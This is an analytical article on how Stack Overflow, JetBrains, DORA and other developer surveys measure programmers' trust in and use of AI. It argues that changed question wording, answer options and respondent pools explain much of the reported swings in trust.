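Much of the published evidence on what programmers think of AI comes from the annual survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. In July 2025, Stack Overflow (2025) announced that trust in AI had reached an all-time low. In October 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87 percent of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI's output, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Between the two surveys, Stack Overflow changed the question, the possible answers and probably the group of people who saw them. These changes alone could produce most of the rise, although programmers may well trust AI more than they did, since the tools have improved.

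| Year | Responses | Use AI now (%) | Use it or plan to (%) | Favorable (%) | Trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 90,000 | 44 | 70 | 77 | 42 |
| 2024 | 65,437 | 62 | 76 | 72 | 43 |
| 2025 | 49,009 | 79 | 84 | 60 | 33 |
| 2026 | 30,903 | 83 | no such answer | 62 | 87 |

The trust column counts everyone who chose an answer expressing trust. TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023) reports that 39 percent somewhat trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 3 percent highly trusted it. The total is 42 percent, although the headline of Stack Overflow's press release (2023) gave 48. The 2023 rates of use come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023). The 83 percent for 2026 comes from *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), an article by Ardan Labs, a training and consulting company.

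### Who answers

The survey is open to the public. In 2025, Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through messages on its site, blog posts, emails to subscribers, banner advertisements and social media posts (Stack Overflow, 2025). Advertisements on Reddit brought in less than 2 percent. The company acknowledges that its most engaged users were more likely to notice an invitation, and 82 percent of respondents visited the site at least several times a month. The next year, Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) asked respondents to share the survey as widely as they could and warned that Qualtrics, which hosts it, blocks several countries, including Iran and Cuba.

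The OECD's *Stack Overflow Survey* says the survey is meant to understand Stack Overflow's own users. Recruiting through the site suits that purpose, but is less suited to supporting claims about developers in general, which Stack Overflow's announcements often make. Stack Overflow is more careful on the page where it drafts its questions, describing the respondents as "self-selecting and weighted toward already-engaged users". As Meng's identity shows, the large number of responses doesn't solve this selection problem.

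The mix of countries also affects the published percentages, because they are not weighted. In 2025, 56 percent of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Germany. If a tenth of the sample came from India instead of Germany, overall trust would be 3.4 points higher, with no change in trust within either country.

### What falling traffic does to the sample

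The number of responses fell by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2026. The latest drop is steeper than the totals suggest because the 2025 survey was open for less than four weeks and the 2026 survey for seven. Weekly responses fell from roughly 13,000 to 4,400. The questionnaire grew from 62 questions to 103, which may have put some people off, but many programmers also visit the site less. TechSpot's *Software developers use AI more than ever, but trust it less* quotes an acknowledgment that traffic has declined, though "in no way" as dramatically as some people suggest. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 percent of respondents say they visit less often for simple questions, while 16 percent visit more often to check the sources behind AI's answers.

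Programmers who now ask a chatbot their questions are less likely to see a survey banner on Stack Overflow. One of them wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that they usually took part but did not remember a notification this time, probably because AI tools had reduced their use of the site. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of programmers use AI every day and that these daily users become half as likely as other programmers to take the survey. Daily users would then make up 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or 43 percent, of the sample.

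Reported trust could be too low because Stack Overflow attracts people who have recently seen AI fail. In 2025, 35 percent of respondents visited the site after having trouble with an AI answer. But a survey promoted as covering AI probably appeals to enthusiasts as well as opponents. The balance between these effects may differ from year to year, so changes in reported trust are about as uncertain as the levels.

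### The old trust question and the new one

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development workflow. In 2026, it asked how much they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents". An agent is an AI program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. The answers changed more than the wording of the question did.

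| 2025 answer | % | 2026 answer | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 3.1 | I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6 |
| Somewhat trust | 29.6 | I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3 |
| Neither trust nor distrust | 21.6 | I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0 |
| Somewhat distrust | 26.1 | I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3 |
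| Highly distrust | 19.6 | I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3 |
| | | Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5 |

The 2025 figures come from Stack Overflow (2025), except for the neutral 21.6 percent, which is what remains after subtracting the other four answers from 100 percent. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) describes the neutral answer as new in 2025, but 26.6 percent of respondents chose it in 2024.

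The 2025 answers form a balanced scale, with two degrees of trust, two of distrust and a midpoint. The 2026 answers describe the circumstances in which people trust AI. Four begin with "I trust it" and only one with "I do not trust it", and there is no midpoint. A programmer who finds that AI code is often wrong, and therefore tests every line, might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, the same person could truthfully choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and would count among the 87 percent.

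Stack Overflow's 87 percent is the sum of the four answers that mention trust. More than half of that total is the 48 percent who trust output they can easily check. The company's summary says this group trusts AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but low-risk tasks were a separate answer, which another 16 percent chose.

### Scoring both years the same way

A fair comparison would apply the same standard to both sets of answers. The answers cannot be matched exactly, because "highly trust" does not mean the same thing as trusting AI with important decisions. But they can be ranked roughly from most to least trusting and added up the same way for both years.

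| Answers that count as trust | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The most trusting answer only | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| The two most trusting answers | 32.7 | 22.9 |
| Those two and the middle one (neutral in 2025, easily verified in 2026) | 54.3 | 71.0 |
| All but the most negative answer | 80.4 | 87.2 |

Depending on the row, trust doubled from a very low level, fell by 10 points, rose by 17 or rose by 7. Stack Overflow compares a 2025 figure close to the one in the second row with the 2026 figure in the fourth. The last row counts people who "somewhat distrust" AI in 2025 as having some trust in it. That may seem too generous, but the 2026 total is about as generous, because it includes people who trust AI with low-risk tasks only.

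The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether trust rose or fell between 2025 and 2026. The new answers are more useful for describing a single year, because they separate programmers who would let AI influence an important decision, about 1 in 15, from the much larger group who use its output after checking it. An employer deciding how much code review to keep would learn more from this distinction than from the old scale.

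### Why the 2025 figure is 29, 31 or 33 percent

Even without the 2026 survey, sources give three figures for trust in 2025. The highest, 33 percent, adds the 3.1 percent who highly trusted AI's accuracy to the 29.6 percent who somewhat trusted it.

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) puts trust at 29 percent, down from 40 percent "in previous years". These figures almost certainly leave out the people who highly trusted AI, because the share who somewhat trusted it was 39 percent in 2023, 40.3 percent in 2024 and 29.6 percent in 2025 (29 with the decimal dropped). In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive describes the same decline as from "about 40" to "about 30 percent". Waters's *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* gives 29 percent in one paragraph and 33 percent in the next, without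 explaining the difference.

The 31 percent is harder to trace. It matches the 31.1 percent of developers with more than 10 years' experience who trusted AI in 2025, but the 2026 announcement compares it with a figure for all respondents. It may instead come from the 2025 press release, which reported that 46 percent of developers distrusted AI's accuracy, up "from 31% last year". If so, the baseline for the rise in trust is the level of distrust in 2024.

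If the 31 percent is mislabeled, it is not the only figure that is. Stack Overflow reported in its 2025 results that the share of professional developers who believed AI struggled with complex tasks fell from 35 to 29 percent. In the accompanying table, 29 percent is the share who rated AI good or very good at such tasks, while 41 percent rated it bad or very poor. The origin of the 31 percent is still a guess, but using 33 instead would hardly change the comparison with 87.

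### Trust among users and non-users

Stack Overflow also asked different groups the trust question in different years. In its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 60,907 people answered the question about using AI, and 61.8 percent of them, or about 37,600, were current users. The trust question got 37,302 answers, so Stack Overflow must have shown it only to current users. In 2025, 33,662 people answered the use question and 33,244 answered the trust question, so nearly everyone must have seen both, including the 21.5 percent who did not use AI. In 2023, according to TechRepublic, the trust figures covered people who used AI or planned to.

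Non-users probably trust AI less, so including them would reduce the 2025 figure even if no user had changed their mind. If no non-user trusted AI, the rate among users was

32.7 / 0.785 = 41.7

or about 42 percent, close to the 43 percent of 2024. This is an upper limit, because any trust among non-users would lower it.

Data on how often people used AI set a lower limit on trust among users. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49 percent of daily users and 30 percent of weekly users trusted AI in the 2025 survey. Daily users made up 47.1 percent of respondents and weekly users 17.7 percent, so together they accounted for about 28.4 of the 32.7 points of overall trust. Even if no one who used AI less than weekly trusted it, the rate for all users was still 28.4 / 0.785, or 36 percent. Trust among users therefore fell by 1 to 7 points in 2025, compared with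 10 points in the published totals.

The reported increase in distrust, from 31 to 46 percent, has the same weakness. If every non-user expressed distrust, the rate among users was (45.7 − 21.5) / 0.785, or about 31 percent, which would mean no increase. Under the less extreme assumption that 70 percent of non-users expressed distrust, the rate among users was 39 percent, 8 or 9 points higher than in 2024. Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers without names, so anyone can calculate the rate among users directly. Until someone does, the "all time low" of 2025 is best read as a decline that a change in the sample exaggerated.

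In 2026 the group asked about trust seems to have changed back. About 17 percent of respondents did not use AI at work, so if everyone had been asked, roughly 2,400 of the 14,304 answers should have come from non-users. Only 74 people ticked "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". Even if everyone who did not trust AI for most tasks was also a non-user, there would be only 1,828 non-users in total. Stack Overflow probably asked few non-users about trust, and some of the apparent recovery since 2025 comes from leaving them out. Counting the missing 17 percent as not trusting AI would lower the 87 percent to about 72 percent.

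### More than half the sample is missing

Only 14,304 of the survey's 30,903 respondents, or 46 percent, answered the trust question, down from 68 percent a year earlier. The survey did not show the question to people who don't use AI, but that explains less than half of the missing answers. If 17 percent of all respondents did not use AI, more than 25,000 did, and about 11,000 of those quit before reaching the question, skipped it or were not shown it for another reason, such as having no job. By comparison, 18,876 people answered the question about job satisfaction.

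The nonresponse formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. If 87 percent of those who answered have some trust in AI, but only 70 percent of the other respondents do, the rate for the whole sample is

0.463 × 87.2 + 0.537 × 70 ≈ 78

or 9 points below the published one. The 70 percent is invented, and the error could go the other way. Skeptics may have grown tired of questions about AI, or heavy users may have been too busy to finish.

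### Favorability: a fall and a rise that may both be wrong

Stack Overflow also asks how favorable people are toward using AI tools in their work. The favorability figure combines the two most positive answers, as Yepis, an analyst at the company, explained in VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow survey reveals growing gen AI usage among developers* (2024). It was 77 percent in 2023, 72 in 2024, 60 in 2025 and 62 in 2026, so it changed much less than reported trust did. If trust had really almost tripled in a year, favorability would probably have risen by more than 2 points.

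The question had the same wording and answer options in 2024 and 2025. In 2026, "somewhat favorable" replaced "favorable" and "neutral" replaced "indifferent". "Somewhat favorable" is easier to agree with than "favorable", so the change could raise the favorable total slightly. Ardan Labs also describes the new question as covering AI agents as well as tools.

The question stayed the same, but the group answering it changed here too. The 45,873 answers in 2024 match the number of people who used AI or planned to, while the 33,412 answers in 2025 include nearly everyone. In 2025, 16.2 percent of respondents neither used AI nor planned to. If none of them were favorable, the overall favorable rate of 59.7 percent implies a rate of 71 percent (59.7 / 0.838) among those who used AI or planned to, compared with 72 percent a year earlier. If a tenth of them were favorable, the rate was 69 percent.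 Nearly all of the 12-point fall could therefore come from including people who neither used AI nor planned to.

Stack Overflow suggests that the first doubts about AI tools came from disappointing results, and interprets the larger fall in 2025 as novelty giving way to pragmatism. Responses from people learning to code give this some support. Their favorability fell from 72.2 to 52.8 percent, and 19.5 percent of them neither used AI nor planned to. Even if none of that group were favorable, the rate among learners who used AI or planned to was at most 66 percent, so it fell by at least 6 points. For professional developers, the same calculation gives a maximum of 72 percent, which matches the 2024 level, so their rate may not have fallen.

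The small rise in 2026 is doubtful for the opposite reason. Stack Overflow reports that 62 percent of all respondents were favorable, and 71 percent of daily users. If the 17 percent who did not use AI had also answered, and every user had been as favorable as the daily ones, users would contribute 59 points (0.83 × 71), and 18 percent of non-users would have to be favorable to reach 62 percent. With more realistic figures, in which 73 percent of users are daily users and 40 percent of other users are favorable, nearly 6 in 10 non-users would have to be favorable, so the 62 percent much more likely describes only AI users.

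On any reasonable assumption, favorability among AI users in 2025 was higher than the 2026 figure of 62 percent. It would have been 76 percent if only users were favorable, and 65 percent if everyone planning to use AI and a fifth of those with no such plans were also favorable. So favorability among users probably fell by at least 3 points between 2025 and 2026. One possible reason is that more people now use AI because an employer expects it, but a change in who takes the survey could have the same effect.

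### What counts as using AI

The most widely repeated adoption figure from the 2025 survey, 84 percent, includes the 5.3 percent of respondents who did not use AI but planned to soon. Current users made up 78.5 percent of all respondents and 80.8 percent of professional developers, which explains why Stack Overflow's own articles sometimes give 80 percent.

Counting planners with current users also hides how fast use grew. Between 2024 and 2025, the combined figure rose 8 points, from 76 to 84 percent, while current use rose almost 17 points, from 61.8 to 78.5 percent. Presumably, many of the previous year's planners, who were already counted in the combined figure, had started using AI.

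Some of the 17-point rise may come from a change in the answer options. In 2024, respondents could say only that they used AI, planned to, or did not. In 2025, Stack Overflow split "yes" into daily, weekly, and "monthly or infrequently". Someone who had tried a coding assistant twice might have answered no in 2024 but chosen "monthly or infrequently" in 2025, just as Gallup's scale picks up occasional users whom a yes-or-no question misses. In 2025, 13.7 percent of respondents chose that option. If half of them would have answered no to the 2024 version, it would have shown about 72 percent using AI in 2025, a rise of 10 points instead of 17.

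In 2026 Stack Overflow changed the question again. It asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work" instead of in the development process, so a programmer who only uses a chatbot to write emails now counts. Respondents also ticked the kinds of tools they used from a list, and lists tend to raise reported use, as the surveys of firms showed. Since both changes should push the figure up, the increase from 78.5 to 83 percent is weak evidence of real growth. Slow growth would be unsurprising because so few people are left who don't use AI.

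Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) combines the four surveys into one series, which shows the share of professional developers who use AI among those who answered the question. It counts respondents as users if they chose any of the three frequencies in 2025 or ticked at least one kind of tool in 2026. Stack Overflow's tables, which use the same definition, give 63.2 percent for 2024 and 80.8 percent for 2025, after about 44 percent in 2023. The nearest published total for 2026 is 83 percent, but it covers all respondents, not just professionals.

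The definition of a professional also changed. Until 2025, it covered people who described themselves as developers by profession. Stack Overflow dropped that question in 2026, so Our World in Data instead counts people who create code as a primary part of their job. A scientist who spends most of the week programming may now be included, while a trained developer who mainly manages others may not. Our World in Data also warns that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey, and that the results may not represent developers worldwide. Harmonizing the definitions makes the series easier to read but can't correct for who responded. The increase from 2023 to 2025 is large enough to be credible evidence of a rise, but a difference of a few points between 2025 and 2026 is not reliable evidence of a change.

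### An hour a day

Stack Overflow claims in its overview of the 2026 results that 80 percent of respondents "used AI at least an hour per day". Its chart shows 26 percent using it for one to two hours, 24 percent for two to four and 31 percent for four or more, which adds up to 81 percent. But the accompanying article describes the 31 percent as a share of daily users, and Ardan Labs also reports these hours "among daily AI users".

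The claim cannot be true of all respondents. Only 83 percent used any AI tool at work, so even if all of them used one daily, the share using it for at least an hour a day would be 81 percent of 83 percent, or 67 percent. A better estimate uses Stack Overflow's finding that 73 percent of people with AI coding assistants or agents use them every day. If that rate holds for all AI users, about 61 percent of respondents use AI daily, and about 49 percent use it for at least an hour a day.

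## Other developer surveys and the check against random samples

Among the other organizations that regularly survey programmers about AI, JetBrains, which makes programming software, reports some of the highest rates of use. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 90 percent of professional developers used AI agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68 percent used them daily. A small Stack Overflow survey in late April had put daily use of agents at 37 percent.

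DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. Circei's *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026) reports that the program is not running a survey this year, so its latest results are in *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Devographics, which runs open surveys of web developers, first asked about opinions of AI in *State of Devs 2026* (2026).

| | JetBrains | DORA | Devographics |
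|---|---|---|---|
| Period | May–July 2026 | mid-2025 | July–September 2026 |
| Responses | over 15,000 | nearly 5,000 | 5,463 |
| Recruitment | online ads, referrals and JetBrains' own channels (2025 method) | blogs, email, social media and word of mouth, plus a panel | open online survey |
| Balancing the sample | regional quotas; weights for region, employment, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains | panel recruits underrepresented groups | none in the published counts |
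| AI question | use of local or cloud coding agents at work | "Do you currently use AI tools as part of your work?" | "what is your overall opinion regarding AI?" |
| Use | 90% weekly, 68% daily | 90% | "extremely prevalent" |
| Nearest measure of trust or satisfaction | 91% satisfaction among Claude Code users (January 2026) | 24% trust output "a lot" or "a great deal" | 50% positive, 39% negative |

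### Which differences the methods explain

In 2025, three surveys asked about AI use in general within a few months of one another. DORA found that 90 percent of respondents used AI, JetBrains found 85 percent (Krill, 2025) and Stack Overflow found 79 percent. DORA's figure is a poor estimate for programming alone because its question covers any part of a person's work, and the job titles listed in its *Survey Questions* (2025) also include designers, sales staff and marketing professionals.

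JetBrains's rate was 6 points higher than Stack Overflow's, more likely because of who responded than how the questions were worded. JetBrains advertises on social networks, while Stack Overflow mostly reaches people who still visit its site. JetBrains's wording should have lowered its rate, because it counted only regular use for coding and development.

DORA reported much more trust in AI than Stack Overflow partly because it counted the middle answer as trust. DORA asked how much people had trusted the quality of AI output in the last three months. Four percent answered "a great deal", 20 percent "a lot", 46 percent "somewhat", 23 percent "a little" and 7 percent "not at all". DORA's report adds the first three answers together and describes 70 percent as having some confidence in AI, more than double the 33 percent in Stack Overflow's survey that year. But Stack Overflow's middle answer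 was neutral, whereas DORA's was a mild form of trust. DORA's figure is 9 points lower than Stack Overflow's if only the top two answers count and 16 points higher if the middle answer is included, so these results don't show that either group trusted AI more.

Devographics asked about AI as a whole, so a programmer who likes coding agents but expects to lose a job to them could answer "negative". That may be why only half of its respondents were positive, compared with the 62 percent in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey who were favorable toward using AI at work. The overview of the Devographics results gives 49 percent positive and 42 percent negative, but the counts in its chart work out to 50 and 39 percent. About 15 percent of respondents were only "slightly positive", and not counting them as positive would reduce the positive share to 35 percent.

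JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports a satisfaction score of 91 percent among Claude Code users. Only 18 percent of developers used Claude Code at work at the time, and people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it. The score is therefore good evidence that the remaining users like the product, but weak evidence of programmers' opinion of AI.

GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, also published the method of a survey from early 2024. More than 97 percent of the 2,000 respondents had used AI coding tools at work at some point. All the respondents worked for companies with at least 1,000 employees, and trying a tool once counted as use, so the result can't be compared with any rate in the table.

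### What weighting can and cannot repair

Of these surveys, JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025) uses the most elaborate weights. After cleaning, 24,534 responses remained. JetBrains' analysts started with people who came from outside advertisements and referrals, because this group should contain fewer JetBrains customers. They weighted the group to match the estimated number of professional developers in each of 19 regions, and set the share of students and unemployed people at 17 percent in every region.

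From this weighted group, the analysts calculated how many developers in each region used each of more than 30 programming languages, how many used JetBrains products and how many had never heard of them. They then added respondents from the company's channels and from advertisements aimed at users of particular languages. They solved a system of more than 30 equations and inequalities to find weights that made the enlarged sample match the earlier shares. Finally, they cut the share of JetBrains users by a tenth, in case customers had been more willing to finish the survey.

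Some of these weights probably improve estimates of AI use. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) found that 32 to 35 percent of developers in China, Japan and South Korea rely almost entirely on agents for their code, compared with about 16 percent in Europe and the UK. Programmers who mainly use C or C++ also write more code by hand than those who use JavaScript. A sample with too many Europeans or C++ programmers would understate agent use, and weights for region and programming language can correct that.

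But the targets for language and product use come from the people who answered the advertisements, not from an independent count. If those people are unusually enthusiastic about AI, weighting will not remove that bias. To see how much error can remain, suppose half the world's programmers live in country A, where 60 percent use AI daily, and half in country B, where 40 percent do. A survey gets 800 responses from A and 200 from B. In both countries, daily users are 1.5 times as likely to respond as other programmers.

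| | Country A (%) | Country B (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all programmers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| True rate of daily use | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Share of responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Daily use among respondents | 69 | 50 | 65 |
| Daily use after weighting by country | 69 | 50 | 60 |

Each response from A gets a weight of 0.625 and each response from B a weight of 2.5, so that the two countries count equally. This removes about 6 of the 15 points of error. The other 10 points remain because weighting doesn't change who responded within each country (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). Weighting also makes the estimate from these 1,000 responses only about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted responses, which is why JetBrains chooses the solution whose weights vary least.

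Also weighting responses for enthusiasm would require knowing how many programmers are enthusiasts, which is close to what the survey is trying to find out. It is easier to avoid attracting too many of them. JetBrains advertised its January 2026 survey as one about tools for work, without mentioning AI and mostly without giving its own name. The organizers of another survey, State of Web Dev AI, couldn't hide the subject. They acknowledge that a survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026).

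### Did daily use of agents rise from 14 to 37 percent?

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* presents the results of the short April "pulse" survey, which had about 1,100 respondents, alongside those of the 2025 annual survey.

| "Are you using AI agents in your work?" | 2025 (%) | April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, daily | 14 | 37 |
| Yes, weekly | 9 | 13 |
| Yes, monthly or infrequently | 8 | 9 |
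| No, but I plan to | 17 | 4 |
| No, but I use other AI that is not autonomous | 37 | 16 |
| No, and I use no other AI | 14 | 21 |

The 2025 baseline seems sound. In DORA's survey from about the same time, 17 percent of those who answered a question on "agent mode" said they used it at least daily. If only AI users answered that question, the rate among all respondents was 15 percent. The two surveys agreed to within 3 points despite different recruitment and wording.

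The increase in the last row is odd because it suggests that more programmers used no AI in 2026 than in 2025. The pulse survey may have reached different people, including more opponents of AI. But in 2025, people who used no AI could also answer "No, but I plan to". In response to a separate question that year, 21.5 percent said they did not use AI, so about 7 points of the people planning to use agents were probably non-users. If they have since dropped their plans, the last row would rise from 14 to 21 percent without anyone giving up AI.

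A different mix of jobs or industries can't explain the growth in daily use either. In the pulse survey, the lowest rate for any listed job was 28 percent, among academic researchers, and the lowest for any listed industry was 17 percent, in energy. Both are above the 2025 average for all respondents. The results could still be skewed if, within each job, people who use agents were more likely to answer a survey about agents.

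If none of Stack Overflow's reported 23-point rise were real growth, daily users of agents would have to be 3.6 times as likely as other people to respond, which is hard to believe. If they were 1.5 times as likely, the true rate would be 28 percent, and 14 points of the rise would be growth. JetBrains' surveys support a large real increase. The share of developers using Claude Code at work went from about 3 percent in spring 2025 to 18 percent in January 2026 and 39 percent in the summer. More than half of Stack Overflow's reported rise is therefore probably growth, but the write-up gives no recruitment details that would allow a closer estimate.

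Results for smaller groups are less reliable. Stack Overflow reports that 50 percent of senior executives use agents daily, and in the heading above that figure it tells readers that their boss is using agents more this year. The percentages published for executives are consistent with a group of about 28 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

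The rate in the April survey is still far below the 68 percent JetBrains found. Some of the difference comes from how the surveys define an agent. Stack Overflow's answer options distinguish agents from AI "that is not autonomous", whereas JetBrains counts agents "in one form or another". A programmer who approves every change that Claude Code makes could therefore answer no to Stack Overflow and yes to JetBrains. Stack Overflow's sample also includes students and managers, but excluding them changes little, since the rate for full-stack developers was 40 percent.

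The two surveys also differ on how many people use no AI, and definitions can't explain that difference. In the JetBrains survey, 90 percent used agents weekly, so at most 10 percent can have used no AI. In the Stack Overflow survey, 21 percent used none. The two companies must have reached different kinds of programmers, so at least one of the samples must be unrepresentative.

### Technology workers in a random sample

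Gallup's panel offers a partial check because its members did not volunteer for a survey about programming. In August 2026, Gallup found that 44 percent of employees in the US technology industry used AI daily, compared with 29 percent in finance, 24 percent in professional services and 16 percent of all employees. The opt-in surveys of programmers produced higher rates. JetBrains found 68 percent for agents alone, and Stack Overflow's 2026 results imply about 61 percent for any AI.

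An industry is a group of employers, while an occupation is a kind of work. Gallup's 44 percent includes accountants, recruiters and sales staff at technology companies, but leaves out programmers at banks, hospitals and government agencies. It is an average of two unknown rates:

44 = *p* × programmers' rate + (1 − *p*) × other employees' rate

where *p* is the share of technology employees who are programmers. The programmers' rate then depends on *p* and on how often their colleagues use AI.

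| Programmers as a share of technology employees | Implied daily use if colleagues use AI like all US employees (16%) | Implied daily use if colleagues use AI like professional services employees (24%) | Highest possible daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 74% | 100% |
| 50% | 72% | 64% | 88% |
| 60% | 63% | 57% | 73% |

These shares are assumptions, but they cover a plausible range. The JetBrains and Stack Overflow rates both fall within the range of implied rates, so Gallup's data give no reason to think either is far off. A rate of 68 percent would be impossible only if programmers made up about two-thirds or more of technology employees. If programmers use AI at least as often as their colleagues, Gallup's result also means that the rate for programmers in the industry is at least 44 percent.

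The comparison is too loose to detect a 10-point error in an opt-in survey. It also excludes programmers in other industries, who may use AI less. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 44 percent of respondents in software development used agents daily, compared with 31 percent of those in banking. JetBrains' rate is worldwide, but American developers seem no less likely to use AI, since 47 percent of them use Claude Code at work, compared with 39 percent worldwide.

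The RPS records occupations, so its computer workers match programmers more closely than Gallup's technology employees do. But if 4 percent of the roughly 3,500 workers in each wave have computer occupations, the sample is 140 people, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The RPS also uses a commercial panel, so checking a developer survey against it would mean comparing two samples of volunteers. The most useful check would be for Gallup to publish a rate for software developers across all industries, combining several quarters to get a large enough sample.

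### Fake and machine-written responses

Some responses to online surveys come from people who lie to get paid, and others come from software. In 2022, Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in survey whether they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 percent of those under 30 said yes. The true share is close to zero. Language models make fake responses harder to detect. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person. The agent passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, questions designed to catch people who aren't reading.

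JetBrains used 34 criteria in 2025 to find suspicious responses. It removed surveys completed too quickly, near-identical responses from the same IP address, and contradictory responses, such as those from respondents aged 18 to 20 who reported more than 16 years of professional experience. For its 2026 question about how programmers produce their code, JetBrains also dropped answers whose parts could not plausibly add up to 100 percent. Even so, the average shares for code written by agents, code written with some AI help and code written by hand add up to 112 percent, partly because respondents chose ranges instead of exact numbers.

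Such checks catch careless people and simple programs. A language model can easily give an invented programmer a consistent age and career, and it is better than a tired person at making percentages add up. Stack Overflow announced that its 2026 survey was "for human developers only", but a program can ignore that request.

If 5 percent of responses are fake and all of them claim daily AI use, a true rate of 50 percent becomes 52.5 percent. The same fakes would raise the rate for a tool with 3 percent true use to nearly 8 percent, so they distort figures for unpopular tools the most. In January 2026, only 3 percent of JetBrains' respondents reported using Codex at work, so no more than about 3 percent could have ticked every tool. Fraud also can't plausibly explain the gap between Stack Overflow's 37 percent and JetBrains' 68 percent, because nearly half the responses in a sample would have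 to be fake.

The risk depends partly on whether respondents are paid. An unpaid survey gives fraudsters little reason to take part, but it relies on people who care about the subject. A paid panel can reach people with no interest in AI and set quotas for each group, but the payment also attracts impostors. The 820 respondents to Perforce's *The State of DevOps Report 2026* (2026) came from a paid commercial panel with quotas for region and job, and the company screened them for attentiveness. Westwood's test suggests that such screening will become less effective.

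### Where commercial interests could enter

Nearly every organization that surveys programmers sells something to them or to their employers. That can influence who answers, what the questions are and which results readers see, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

A company recruiting for a survey can reach its own customers most easily. JetBrains weights its results to correct for this. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed just over 1,100 programmers, some of them from its own online community. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 72 percent of developers who have tried AI coding tools use them daily. If 10 percent of its respondents had never tried them, the rate for all respondents would be about 65 percent. Perforce chose people who influence purchases and know about DevOps, a set of practices for building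 and running software, so their answers can't represent those of ordinary programmers.

A sponsor can also help write the questions. OpenAI, which sells AI tools to programmers, helped Stack Overflow design its February 2026 survey about learning. Stack Overflow reported that 58 percent of the almost 900 respondents used AI at work every day, up from 47 percent in its 2025 annual survey. This is slightly below the 61 percent implied by the 2026 annual survey, so there is no sign that OpenAI's involvement inflated the result. The choice of subject is a subtler influence. Roselli (2025), in *My Thoughts on the State of Surveys*, points out that 23 percent of the questions in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey were about AI, which guaranteed many findings about AI whatever programmers answered.

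Google Cloud, which runs DORA, sells AI tools, and DORA's *Sponsors* (2025) lists Swarmia, which measures programmers' work. DORA nonetheless has a reputation for neutrality. Circei, whose company Waydev sells software for measuring programmers' work, describes it as the last widely trusted source of comparisons not produced by someone selling a platform. DORA did publish findings that don't help to sell AI, including that 61 percent of respondents never used agent mode. Google Cloud (2025) listed the 90 percent adoption rate first among its other findings, but also mentioned that 30 percent had little or no trust in AI's code.

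JetBrains provides the clearest example of selective presentation. Its summer 2026 article reports that use of GitHub Copilot fell from 29 to 21 percent of developers and use of Cursor from 18 to 12 percent. For JetBrains' own AI tools, the article gives only the current figure of about 9 percent and describes them as "seeing adoption", although in January JetBrains had put their use at 11 percent.

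## How much code AI writes: commits, editor logs and company claims

Surveys count the programmers who use AI. Other statistics measure the share of code that AI produces, and the latest values run from about 5 percent to more than 80 percent. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, stated in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4 percent of commits on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, put AI's share of production code at about 27 percent for the first quarter of 2026.

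| AI share | Date | What counts as AI's work | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | March 2026 | commits by Claude Code | public commits on GitHub |
| 5.3% | July 2026 | commits that name any AI tool | commits to widely used open-source packages |
| 29% | end of 2024 | functions that a classifier attributes to AI | new Python functions by US users of GitHub |
| 41% | undated | not defined | "the code on GitHub" |
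| 52.7% | spring 2026 | code that developers believe AI wrote | code at companies using DX |
| 20–30% | by mid-2025 | code "written by software" | code in Microsoft's repositories |
| 75% | April 2026 | AI-generated code that engineers approved | new code at Google |
| over 80% | May 2026 | lines attributed to Claude | lines merged into Anthropic's codebase |
| about 80% | spring 2026 | not defined | code at OpenAI |

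### Signatures in commits

When a coding agent saves a change as a commit, it can name itself as co-author in the commit message or appear as the author. Analysts estimate AI's share of commits by searching the histories of many projects for the names of known AI tools, then dividing the number of matching commits by the total. Each commit counts once, whether it changed one line or ten thousand. The method misses code that a programmer pastes from a chatbot, because nothing in the commit identifies the tool.

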